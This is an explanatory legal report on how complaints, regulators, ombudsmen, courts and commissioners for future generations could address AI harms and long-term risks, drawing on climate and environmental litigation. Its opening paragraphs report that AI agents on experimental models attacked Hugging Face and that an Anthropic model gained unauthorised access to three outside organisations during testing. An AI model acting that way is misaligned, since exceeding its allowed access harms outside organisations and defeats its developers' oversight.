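In October the Commission's Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the EU AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the Office considered them insufficient. It seems to have acted on its own initiative rather than in response to a complaint.

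On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had reached any organisations based in the EU. Its spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

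Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The companies can point to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (quoted in Springlex, *Article 89 Monitoring actions*). The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, which seem to fit that description.

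The Commission's best answer is probably Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little purpose if the duty began only at release. Stanciuc reports a similar argument from people familiar with the matter, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

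Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, so a model outside that definition may never trigger the duty. The Commission would have a better case if the model was already on sale in Europe when the incident happened, or if the company released it later without properly assessing what went wrong. If the companies' reading prevails, the AI Office would have little power over a model that a company trains and uses only internally, however dangerous it is.

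### When the regulator does nothing

European data protection law gives complainants stronger rights than the AI Act does. A complainant can go to court if the regulator rejects the complaint or says nothing about it for three months. In a 2023 case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that judges must review the regulator's decision in full. Only people whose own data is at issue can use this route, whereas anyone can complain under Article 85 of the AI Act. Even a successful complainant cannot always insist on a penalty, because the Court held in 2024 that a regulator may find a breach and decide that no further measure is necessary.

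The AI Act contains no similar right to go to court. If a national authority ignores a complaint, the complainant's options depend on that country's administrative law. If the AI Office ignores one, the *Plaumann* test will usually prevent a challenge in the EU courts.

Anyone who lives in the EU can complain to the European Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Complaining is free, and complainants need not have suffered harm, but they must first have raised the problem with the institution. The Ombudsman can inspect the institution's files and recommend a change, but cannot make it comply. The Ombudsman cannot investigate companies or national authorities.

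The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Ombudsman that the European Commission was not properly checking how Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters, enforced data protection law. In 2022 the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, suggested that the Commission obtain regular overviews of the Irish regulator's large cases. The next month, the Commission agreed to request similar overviews from every national regulator. The complaint improved supervision across the EU but did not decide any case against a company.

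Other inquiries have dealt more directly with AI. In 2024, O'Reilly asked the Commission how it used AI in its decision-making. She also found that Europol, the EU's police agency, had mishandled a conflict of interest when an official left to join Thorn, an organisation that develops AI tools for detecting images of child abuse.

If the AI Office left a serious complaint unanswered for a year, the Ombudsman could criticise the delay and ask for an explanation. She would be much less likely to say that the Office had misjudged how dangerous a model was.

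An institution can also disregard a recommendation. In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman reported that the tax authority had treated more than 200 families unfairly by stopping their childcare benefits, and recommended compensation. The authority, which also used an algorithm to select benefit claims for checks, did not pay the families promptly. The scandal turned out to involve tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

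### Equality bodies

Equality bodies are public agencies that help people who face discrimination. The EU adopted two directives in May 2024 to strengthen them, and member states had until 19 June 2026 to put the new rules into national law. States must give the bodies enough money and staff, protect their independence and let them investigate suspected discrimination.

Each equality body must also be able to submit observations to a court, and each state must give its body at least one further power: to sue on behalf of victims, to support victims in their own cases, or to sue in its own name in the public interest. The last power is the most useful against diffuse harm because the body does not need to find a victim, but a state can comply with the directives without granting it.

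Belgium's equality body used such a power to sue Feryn, a company that installed garage doors, after one of its directors said publicly that it would not hire immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. Although no rejected applicant came forward, the Court of Justice held in 2008 that the statement was direct discrimination because it was likely to discourage people from applying.

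In Finland, the official who enforces discrimination law challenged a credit company's scoring system after a man complained that the company had refused him a loan to buy building materials online. The system relied on statistics about other people of his sex, age, first language and place of residence. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 a tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened the company with a €100,000 fine. The prohibition covered later applicants as well as the man who complained.

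Some equality bodies can only give an opinion. In a 2025 ruling that did not bind Meta, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's algorithm discriminated by showing job advertisements for receptionists mostly to women and for mechanics mostly to men.

Article 77 of the AI Act should make discrimination cases easier to prove, because equality bodies can now get documents that an individual complainant would not see. These bodies still have to connect the harm to a protected characteristic such as sex, age or ethnic origin, so a model that endangered everybody equally would not count as discriminatory.

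### The Federal Trade Commission

The closest American equivalent is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Anyone can report a company to the FTC, but it does not resolve individual complaints, and private people cannot enforce the ban themselves.

People who complain to a US agency usually cannot ask a judge to make it act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs that had not been approved for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that courts normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, partly because the agency knows best how to use its limited staff. The Court did review the agency's decision in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, because that case concerned a refusal to make rules.

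In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of its GPT models. By July the agency had sent OpenAI a demand for information about its data security and about false statements that ChatGPT made about people. It is unclear whether the complaint prompted this. More than two years later the FTC had announced no charges, and the non-profit could not find out why or force a decision.

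The FTC can also order companies to answer questions without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In July 2024 it questioned eight companies about "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set individual prices. In September 2025 it asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. These inquiries can reveal practices that customers could not have discovered themselves.

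When the FTC does bring a case, it can get orders that do much more than compensate victims. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models that the company had developed with users' pictures. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security, after its system wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters.

Even if a complaint leads the FTC to act, a later administration can undo the result. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review earlier investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation. That December the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews.

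Regulators need some freedom to choose their cases, because if every complainant could force an investigation, the most persistent would decide how an agency spent its time. A duty to give reasons by a deadline would preserve that freedom and make inaction easier to criticise. The AI Office already has this duty towards national authorities, and EU legislators could extend it to the public.

### The test cases before a regulator

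Case A, the scoring system that overcharges five million people, suits this route well. A customer can complain on suspicion alone, and a regulator can demand the formula and check it. In Europe the customer should probably start with the data protection authority, because the customer can go to court if that authority does not respond. An equality body could help if the system charged women or older people more. In the United States the FTC could treat the overcharge as an unfair practice, but customers could not force it to.

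In case B, the scientific panel is the most promising place to take evidence. The panel can warn the Commission before any harm occurs, and if the Commission accepts the warning, it can restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market. The panel would be much less useful against a decision to train a model that the company had no plans to sell. In the United States, the FTC or a state attorney general would have the strongest case against a company that had misled customers about safety.

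Case C, where the main losses fall on people not yet born, fits less easily. The AI Act defines systemic risk to include harm to "society as a whole", and the code of practice that helps developers comply lists loss of control over AI among the risks they should assess. The panel could therefore raise an alert if the danger came from a particular model. It could not do so over a government's decision to hand an essential service to many ordinary AI systems. A national ombudsman could examine that decision, but most ombudsmen deal with people whom officials have already treated badly. Hungary created an ombudsman with a specific duty to future generations.

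## Claims made on behalf of future generations

People who are not yet born cannot complain or sue, but some courts have found ways to protect them, nearly always in cases about forests or the climate. Pedersen and Sulyok (2024), in *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance*, describe a sharp rise over five years in the number of such suits and of favourable judgments. The judgments rest on quite different legal ideas, some of which would be much easier to apply to AI than others.

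### Children suing for the unborn

In 1990 a group of Filipino children, represented by their parents, asked a court to cancel every timber licence in the country. They claimed to act for their own generation and for "generations yet unborn". According to their complaint, the country's rainforest had shrunk from about 16 million hectares to 1.2 million in about 25 years, and the government had licensed companies to log 3.89 million hectares. A trial judge dismissed the case as too vague and too political.

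In *Oposa vs. Factoran* (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court revived a lawsuit brought by children. Justice Hilario Davide reasoned that every generation has a responsibility to preserve nature for the next, so the children could sue on behalf of their successors. By defending their own right to a healthy environment, they were also carrying out that responsibility. Their cause of action came from the constitutional right to "a balanced and healthful ecology".

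Justice Florentino Feliciano agreed with the result but thought this right was too broad for defendants to know what they had to do. He wanted the children to identify a more specific right. He also read the ruling as letting people sue companies as well as the government, which would matter a great deal in a case against an AI developer.

The court sent the case back for trial without cancelling any licences, and told the children they would have to add the logging companies as defendants. The children did not pursue the case further. In 2010 the court adopted a rule that lets any Filipino citizen sue to enforce environmental law on behalf of unborn generations.

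In *The end of cute* (2015), the Philippine law professor Dante Gatmaytan argues that both the ruling and the rule are pointless, because the children would have won just as easily by relying only on their own rights. He allows that invoking the unborn would matter if it changed what the claimants asked for, such as stronger protection because the damage would last for centuries.

Gatmaytan's criticism is convincing for forests, which living children and their descendants both need. It is weaker in case C, where a government or company gives AI systems a role that later generations cannot take back. People alive today might benefit from that decision, so a court that considered only their interests could miss most of the loss.

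### Young people's own future freedom

In *Neubauer* (2021), Germany's Constitutional Court held that people not yet born do not have fundamental rights. Article 20a of the constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, "mindful also of its responsibility towards future generations". But individuals cannot sue on that article alone, so the young claimants had to show that the government was restricting their own freedom.

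A German statute required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions 55% below 1990 levels by 2030. The government's expert advisers had estimated that from 2020 Germany could emit about 6.7 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and still do its share to limit warming. The statute let it use up most of that by 2030. Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, so the claimants would have faced severe restrictions on how they lived after that. In a statement quoted by Clean Energy Wire, the court objected that the law would "irreversibly offload major emission reduction burdens onto periods after 2030".

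The court's order was narrower than its reasoning. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) explains that the statute was unconstitutional only because it did not specify reductions from 2031 onwards in enough detail, so the 2030 target remained in force. Germanwatch's *Historic win for climate constitutional complaint* (2021), a joint statement with other campaign groups, notes that the legislature had until the end of 2022 to amend the law. The legislature did so within months and went further than the court required, raising the 2030 target to 65% and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

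After this success, young people brought eleven similar complaints against Germany's individual states, but the Constitutional Court declined to hear them, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Constitutional court declines to accept climate cases against state legislatures*. The states had no emissions budgets of their own, so the claimants could not show that a state was using up their share.

South Korea's Constitutional Court reached a similar result in August 2024. It had combined four cases, including one with a claimant who was still a fetus when his case began. The judges unanimously held that the country's climate law was unconstitutional because it set no targets for 2031 to 2049, but they left the 2030 target in place. They gave the legislature until 28 February 2026 to correct the law. In November 2025 the government announced that it would cut emissions to 53% to 61% below 2018 levels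 by 2035.

### A constitutional duty in Montana

Montana's constitution requires the state to maintain a clean and healthful environment "for present and future generations". In *Held v. Montana*, sixteen young people challenged a state law that barred officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as coal mines and power plants. The claimants won at trial in 2023, and Montana's Supreme Court upheld the ruling six to one in December 2024. The court rejected the argument that Montana's emissions were too small to matter, because accepting it would mean the state could never breach its duty.

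The young plaintiffs had standing because climate change was already harming them, for example through wildfire smoke. The reference to future generations helped define the state's duty but did not give anyone standing.

The ruling removed the ban on considering emissions but did not require officials to refuse any project. In 2025 the legislature passed laws that require agencies to assess some emissions, but the assessment is only informational and is not grounds for denying a permit.

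### Future generations as rights-holders in Colombia

Colombia's Supreme Court went furthest in 2018, when 25 children and young adults sued over deforestation in the Amazon. The court held that fundamental rights protect people not yet born as well as the living, and recognised the Colombian Amazon as having rights. It gave the government four months to produce a plan against deforestation and five months to draw up an "intergenerational pact" for the forest with the claimants, scientists and local communities.

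The government missed these deadlines. A year after the ruling, Dejusticia, which had helped bring the case, reported that the pact still did not exist. National deforestation fell to a record low in 2023 but rose by more than 40% in 2024. Armed groups control much of the region, and their decisions about whether to allow clearing probably affected these figures more than the judgment did. Recognising the rights of the unborn gave the claimants a strong ruling without giving the court the means to enforce it.

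### *Juliana* and *Lighthiser*

The claimants in *Juliana v. United States*, filed in 2015, were 21 young people, an environmental organisation and the climate scientist James Hansen, who sued as guardian for future generations. They asked a federal court to order the government to prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2020 by two votes to one. It accepted that some of the young people had suffered concrete injuries but held that designing and supervising such a plan was beyond a court's power. It therefore did not have to decide whether Hansen could represent people not yet born.

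The claimants then asked only for a declaration that the government had violated their rights. The appeals court ordered the trial judge to dismiss that version too, and the case ended in March 2025 when the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear it.

Two months later, 22 young people sued in *Lighthiser v. Trump* over three executive orders promoting fossil fuels. Judge Dana Christensen found strong evidence that climate change was harming them. But he dismissed the case in October 2025, because an injunction would have required him to review a vast number of agency decisions and because he considered himself bound by *Juliana*. The claimants appealed.

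The Montana claimants made a much simpler request, that the court strike down a particular law. This probably explains the difference in results better than any disagreement about future generations, since the judges in all three cases accepted that young people were already being hurt. An American suit over the long-term effects of AI would have a better chance if it challenged one specific rule, such as a law forbidding an agency to consider those effects, than if it asked a judge to supervise national AI policy.

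### What constitutions and law professors say

Many countries already have constitutional wording that claimants could use. In *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (2021), Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler searched the world's constitutions and found that 81 of 196 (41%) explicitly mention future generations. The legal force of these passages varies widely, and some are in preambles, which courts often cannot enforce. Many concern only the environment or natural resources, so a claimant worried about AI would have to persuade a judge to read them more broadly.

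Legal academics seem open to stronger protection for future generations. For *Protecting Future Generations* (2021), Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed 516 law professors across the English-speaking world. On average, the professors wanted the law to protect future generations more than three times as much as they thought it currently did, and about as much as they thought it protected people alive today. About 72% considered law among the most predictable and feasible ways to influence the long-term future. The survey responses also indicated that courts had a plausible legal basis for granting standing to future generations in at least some cases.

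Both studies came from the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation that wanted the law to do more for future generations. Professors who shared that interest may also have been more likely to complete the survey. Even if the numbers are representative, professors do not decide cases, and seeing a plausible basis for standing in some cases is not the same as predicting that a judge would grant it.

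### Asking an international court for advice

An international court can sometimes explain what states must do without anyone proving an injury. The UN General Assembly and Security Council can ask the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for an advisory opinion on any legal question. Other UN bodies can ask about legal questions within their work if the General Assembly has authorised them. Individuals, charities and single states cannot request an opinion.

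Campaigners can press governments to seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice (ICJ). In 2019 law students in the Pacific began urging governments to take climate change to the court. Vanuatu took up the idea, and the UN General Assembly adopted its request without a vote in March 2023. A group worried about AI could try the same approach. The United States and China have no veto in the General Assembly, although they could lobby other states to vote against a request or weaken the question.

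A UN agency can ask the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for an advisory opinion only on legal questions within its own field of work. In 1996 the ICJ refused to tell the World Health Organization whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful, because the organisation deals with health and not with the legality of weapons. On the same day it answered a similar question from the General Assembly, but could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its own survival was at stake. The judges could be just as divided about an AI system that a government considered vital to its defence.

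In its July 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ unanimously held that states must use their best efforts to prevent significant harm to the climate, including harm caused by private companies under their authority. A state that fails to act, for instance by continuing to license or subsidise fossil fuels, may be breaking international law. The court also said that states should take the interests of future generations into account, though it used this as a guide to interpreting other duties and did not give those generations a claim of their own.

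The Inter-American Court of Human Rights published a climate opinion the same month, at the request of Chile and Colombia. It recognised a right to a healthy climate and held that no state may lawfully cause massive, irreversible damage to the climate and the environment. That reasoning could help someone worried about a permanent loss of control over AI, but the court was interpreting human rights in an environmental emergency that scientists had documented for decades.

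Advisory opinions are not binding, but national judges can rely on them, and governments find it harder to deny a duty after a court has described it.

### When one state can sue another

A state can normally sue only over a wrong to itself or its citizens. But some duties, called obligations *erga omnes* ("towards all"), are owed to every state, and any state can complain about a breach without having suffered special harm. Gambia sued Myanmar in 2019 for alleged genocide against the Rohingya, relying on a similar principle that applies among the parties to a treaty, and the ICJ let the case proceed. In its 2025 opinion, the ICJ held that states' duties to protect the climate system are owed to all.

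This solves the problem of standing but not of jurisdiction, because the ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued nine nuclear powers in 2014 for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, so only those cases went ahead. The court dismissed all three because it found that no dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

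A suit over AI would face the same obstacle, because neither the United States nor China, where most frontier developers are based, accepts the court's general jurisdiction. Britain accepts it with exceptions, so another state could at least try to sue Britain over its supervision of Google DeepMind. That state would still have to show that Britain had broken an existing duty under international law.

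### Must states already regulate extinction risk?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already requires states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They derive this duty by combining the precautionary principle with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

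The second step matters because human rights bodies can hear complaints. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that states must address "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has required governments to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues conclude that a state must assess the risks of AI and regulate its developers, both public and private.

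The argument is plausible, but each step has a gap. First, it is unclear whether the precautionary principle binds states outside environmental and health law. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general rule, and some scholars confine it to the environment. In 2025 the ICJ used it to interpret states' climate duties without treating it as an independent duty. It is also disputed whether the principle requires states to act or, as in *Pfizer*, only permits them to. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge these disagreements but resolve them in favour of a duty.

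The right to life offers limited support for claims on behalf of future generations. Pedersen and Sulyok cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) as evidence that a danger need not be imminent, because the Human Rights Committee considered threats that low-lying islands would face in 10 to 15 years. But the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A state accused of neglecting AI risk could also argue that it still had time to act. The islanders won on other grounds, including their right to maintain their culture. Pedersen and Sulyok describe the ruling on culture as an indirect recognition of future generations.

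Even a state that accepted the duty could choose how to fulfil it. Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave open what regulation should look like, so a government could point to whatever rules it already had, as the European Union would with the AI Act. A government that had not passed an AI safety law and did not supervise developers would be in a weaker position, because the European decisions on dangerous activities require some system of control.

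The last obstacle is finding a forum. The Human Rights Committee can hear individual complaints only against states that have accepted that procedure, and the United States, Britain and China have not. Its findings are also not strictly binding. Someone living in France, where the AI developer Mistral is based, could bring a complaint against France, but would have to show that French inaction put them personally in danger.

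A treaty could fill some of these gaps. The Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires each member to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not specifically address extinction. Individuals also have no international court in which to enforce the treaty.

### Who the future people are

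One philosophical objection to such claims, known as the non-identity problem, is that today's decisions affect which people will exist. A child conceived a month later would be a different child. A major decision about AI would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century almost everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. A person born in 2110 could not truthfully say that a different decision would have made their life better, because they would never have been born if the decision had been different.

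In 1982 the English Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a girl with severe disabilities, who argued that doctors should have warned her mother about an infection so that her mother could have ended the pregnancy. The judges could not award damages by comparing the girl's life with never having existed.

The objection is strong against a claim for compensation but much weaker against a claim based on a public duty like Montana's, because a court can decide whether the state has looked after the environment for future generations without knowing who will be in them. The problem did not arise in *Neubauer* because the claimants were already alive.

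An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would violate no future person's rights, because later generations would never exist. Many philosophers still regard the loss of those generations as the worst part of the disaster, but a lawyer would do better to base a claim on the rights of people alive now, who would be killed.

### Who instructs their lawyer

A lawyer normally follows a client's instructions. In *Existential Advocacy* (2024), Bliss studied lawyers and other advocates who work to prevent human extinction, interviewing 53 people and observing the Legal Priorities Project from inside. One interviewee said that future generations "don't get to chime in because: no time travel". Some doubted that they could "represent" people who could never send them a message.

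The advocates' partial answer was to assume that future people would want their basic needs met, and that they would want to keep their options open, since values change greatly over the centuries. Both assumptions support preventing extinction or a permanent dictatorship. They are much less help in ordinary disputes, such as how fast a country should adopt AI in its hospitals.

Bliss also found advocates who worried that answering only to an imaginary client would let them pursue their own preferences. A living claimant, by contrast, may want a quick settlement while the lawyers want a precedent that helps people a century from now.

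People who cannot give instructions can sometimes still be represented. When an English family wants to change the terms of a trust, a judge can agree on behalf of beneficiaries who are not yet born, but normally only if the change benefits them. This works because the court knows what the unborn beneficiaries stand to gain, which is usually money. Nobody can define future generations' interest in the development of AI so precisely.

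Claims made on behalf of future generations can also distract from people who are being harmed now. Wewerinke-Singh and Ramsay (2024), in *Echoes Through Time*, observe that judges respond to personal experience, which future generations do not yet have. Speculation about their lives may overshadow the accounts of people whom climate change is already hurting, and may suggest that the problem can wait. The same could happen with AI if a court heard about possible dangers in 2100 while an automated benefits system was wrongly cutting off families today.

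### They may gain as well as lose

The claimants in the forest and climate cases could plausibly say that almost everyone in the future would be worse off if the damage continued. But AI could also benefit future people by curing diseases, making energy cheaper and helping prevent other disasters. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues against regulating AI to reduce existential risk, on the grounds that its benefits are more certain than the danger. Lawyers on both sides of a case over releasing a model could therefore claim to represent the same unborn people.

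Possible gains do not cancel out the risk. Delaying a useful technology by five years harms the people who would have benefited during those years, but extinction or a permanent loss of control cannot be undone. This is a good reason to give special weight to irreversible decisions. However, the argument depends on the delay reducing the risk, which it might not if rival developers carried on.

### What carries over from climate to AI

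Druzin and colleagues compare AI today with climate change in the early 1990s, when the science was less settled and small island states were already demanding action. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, said of conclusive evidence, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The comparison is a fair argument for governments to act early, but it is less encouraging for litigants. Governments wrote precaution into a climate treaty in 1992, but courts did not order them to cut emissions until more than twenty years later, after repeated scientific assessments and many national climate laws.

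Climate claimants also have a common unit of measurement. A tonne of carbon dioxide has roughly the same effect wherever it is emitted, so a judge can compare a country's emissions with a global limit. AI risk has no such unit. Bliss cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. Like Dario Amodei's estimate, that figure covers AI as a whole and not any one model.

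These methods add little in case A, where a scoring system overcharges five million people, because those people are alive and can sue for their own losses. They also add little in case B, where a model has a small chance of causing mass harm, because living people can argue that it threatens their own lives. An advisory opinion might help more, since the General Assembly could ask about the duties of all states without identifying a dangerous model. However, it would take years and could not order a developer to stop.

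Case C fits *Neubauer* better, particularly if a government makes the decision. *Neubauer* protects people from a law that uses up their future freedom, and a law that permanently handed essential institutions to AI systems could use up the future freedom of today's children. The children would have to show that the change was irreversible, whereas the German claimants could point to a carbon budget. They would also need a right that covered the loss, such as political freedom or the right to vote, since Article 20a protects only nature and animals. If a company made the decision alone, *Neubauer* would help only if the children could show that the state had a duty to prevent it.

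## Commissioners and guardians for future generations

The children who sued in Germany and the Philippines had to organise their own cases, but a few governments employ an official, usually called a commissioner, ombudsman or guardian, to look after the interests of people not yet born. Most can advise but cannot stop anything. The table compares four offices by the powers that matter most in a dispute.

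| Office | Give opinions on plans or laws | Obtain information | Investigate | Delay a decision | Go to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 2008–2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Could ask an authority to suspend a decision | Yes |
| Hungary, since 2012 | Yes | Mainly through the chief ombudsman | Mainly through the chief ombudsman | No | Only through the chief ombudsman |
| Israel, 2001–2006 | Yes | Yes | Bills and regulations only | Yes, in practice | No |
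| Wales, since 2016 | Yes | During a review | Public bodies only | No | No specific power |

### Hungary's commissioner

In 2001 an environmental group called Protect the Future drafted a bill for a Hungarian ombudsman for future generations, with help from the lawyer László Sólyom. The bill failed, but Sólyom later became president, and parliament created the post almost unanimously in late 2007, according to the Hungarian Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2009*. Three votes to fill the post failed before one succeeded, according to slides published by the OECD. Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, won election in May 2008 and by December had an office of about 40 people, according to Converge, a European research project.

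Fülöp could investigate complaints, call on a polluter to stop and challenge official decisions in court. If a decision threatened severe and irreversible environmental damage, he could ask the authorities to suspend it. His best-known case concerned a straw-burning power plant planned near the vineyards of Tokaj, a World Heritage site. He found fault with the permits, and the developer never built the plant.

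A new Hungarian government with a two-thirds majority rewrote the constitution in 2011. From January 2012, a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights replaced the country's four ombudsmen, and a deputy took over the work on future generations, according to the Hungarian Parliament. FDSD, a charity that studies democracy and sustainability, says the deputy can comment on draft laws and people can still petition the office. But the deputy has a much smaller staff and has to persuade the commissioner to open a case or go to the Constitutional Court. A commissioner who refuses only has to explain why to parliament. Fülöp stayed on as deputy for a few months and then resigned.

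The same reform ended the term of Hungary's data protection commissioner early. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled this unlawful, because EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent. No EU law gave the commissioner for future generations similar protection.

The deputy still has some influence. In 2018 the Constitutional Court struck down a bill that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The deputy at the time, Gyula Bándi, had objected to the bill, but the country's president took it to court.

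### Israel's power of delay

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed a former judge, Shlomo Shoham, to run it. He could examine any bill that might harm future generations and attach an opinion to it, according to FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017). He could also initiate bills, and his fields included science, the environment and natural resources, according to a paper published by the World Future Council (2016).

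Shoham's most effective power was the right to enough time to prepare an opinion, which could delay a committee's vote. Some bills, such as those accompanying the annual budget, had to pass by a fixed date, so ministers had a reason to bargain with him. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* cites the World Future Council's view that this power amounted to an informal veto.

When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not appoint a successor, and it later repealed the law. Some members had complained about the cost and his interference in their work.

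Lawmakers therefore removed or weakened the two offices most able to obstruct them. Two cases prove little, and Hungary's reform also affected three ombudsmen who were not responsible for future generations. Even so, if a guardian could delay a valuable AI project, someone would probably try to abolish the post.

### The Welsh commissioner

The Welsh commissioner's office has lasted longer but has weaker powers. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long term and set objectives that serve seven national goals. It covers 55 public bodies, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). The commissioner can advise these bodies and monitor how well they meet their objectives. Derek Walker, the current commissioner, serves until 2030.

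The Welsh commissioner's strongest power is a review under Section 20 of the Act, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026). He began one into Welsh energy policy in July 2026. After such a review, a public body must take all reasonable steps to follow his recommendations, unless it judges that it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to achieve the same end.

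Most of the work is advice. Walker told a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, that his office had given 825 pieces of advice and support in nine months, compared with 540 in the whole previous year. In 2025 he recommended that every public body pay a "real living wage", a voluntary rate above the legal minimum. The transcript, the Senedd's *Equality and Social Justice Committee* (2026), records that about 90% accepted this at least in principle, and that four bodies joined the 13 already accredited for paying it.

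The office has had a budget of about £1.5 million a year for much of its history. The Caerphilly Observer reports that the same committee heard the budget called laughable and the Act criticised as lacking teeth.

The commissioner's largest apparent success came in 2019, when the Welsh first minister cancelled a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. Walker's predecessor, Sophie Howe, had opposed the road, but the first minister gave cost and environmental damage as his reasons and might have made the same decision without her.

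The Act has been much less useful in court. In 2019 a claimant tried to stop Neath Port Talbot council from closing Cymer Afan, a secondary school, by arguing that the council had breached the Act. Mrs Justice Lambert refused permission for a judicial review. BBC News' *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'* quotes her as calling the Act's duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". In her view it protected people as a group, so no single person could enforce it through judicial review. Oldham (2019), a barrister for the council, describes a narrower decision, in which the judge assumed for the sake of argument that the claimant could sue. The accounts are compatible because the judge also found the closure consistent with the council's published objectives.

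A refusal of permission carries little weight as a precedent, so another claimant might do better, but the wording of the Act would still be an obstacle. In March 2026 the Senedd committee found that the Act lacks the power to hold public bodies to account and called for reform before the 2030 election (Senedd, *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised*, 2026).

Walker lists AI among his areas of focus in *Cymru Can The Long View* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2026). On 21 November 2026 he called for a pause on approving new AI data centres in Wales until national guidance and safeguards exist (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). He cannot impose this pause, but his request may carry weight with the Welsh ministers and councils who decide planning applications, because the Act applies to them.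 It does not cover private companies that train models, even in Wales.

### Malta, the United Nations and the European Union

Malta proposed in 1992 that countries appoint guardians for future generations, and created its own twenty years later. The prime minister appointed Harry Vassallo, a lawyer and environmentalist, as its chairperson in 2019 on the environment minister's recommendation, according to The Malta Independent's *Harry Vassallo named Guardian of Future Generations* (2019). The government therefore chooses the person who is supposed to scrutinise it. The European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* describes the guardian as a commission that audits government sectors and lists it among "inspiring practices", but gives no example of a decision that the guardian changed.

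The United Nations has not appointed a special envoy for future generations, although its members took note of a proposal for one when they adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. Tilbury's *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026) reports that a UN budget committee declined to fund the envoy in June 2025. The UN's *Paragraph 32(a)*, a page that tracks progress on the declaration, describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the organisation's finances and reforms. SOIF's *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* proposes paying for the envoy with philanthropic money. The tasks it lists for the envoy are to support governments and take part in negotiations, which would not allow the envoy to investigate a company or sue a state.

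The European Union moved faster. Glenn Micallef, its commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport, belongs to the EU's executive, so he is not an independent watchdog. The Commission adopted its strategy on intergenerational fairness on 5 March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission presents first ever Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026). The Commission promised an index of fairness between generations and a progress report in early 2028, before the UN reviews its own declaration later that year.

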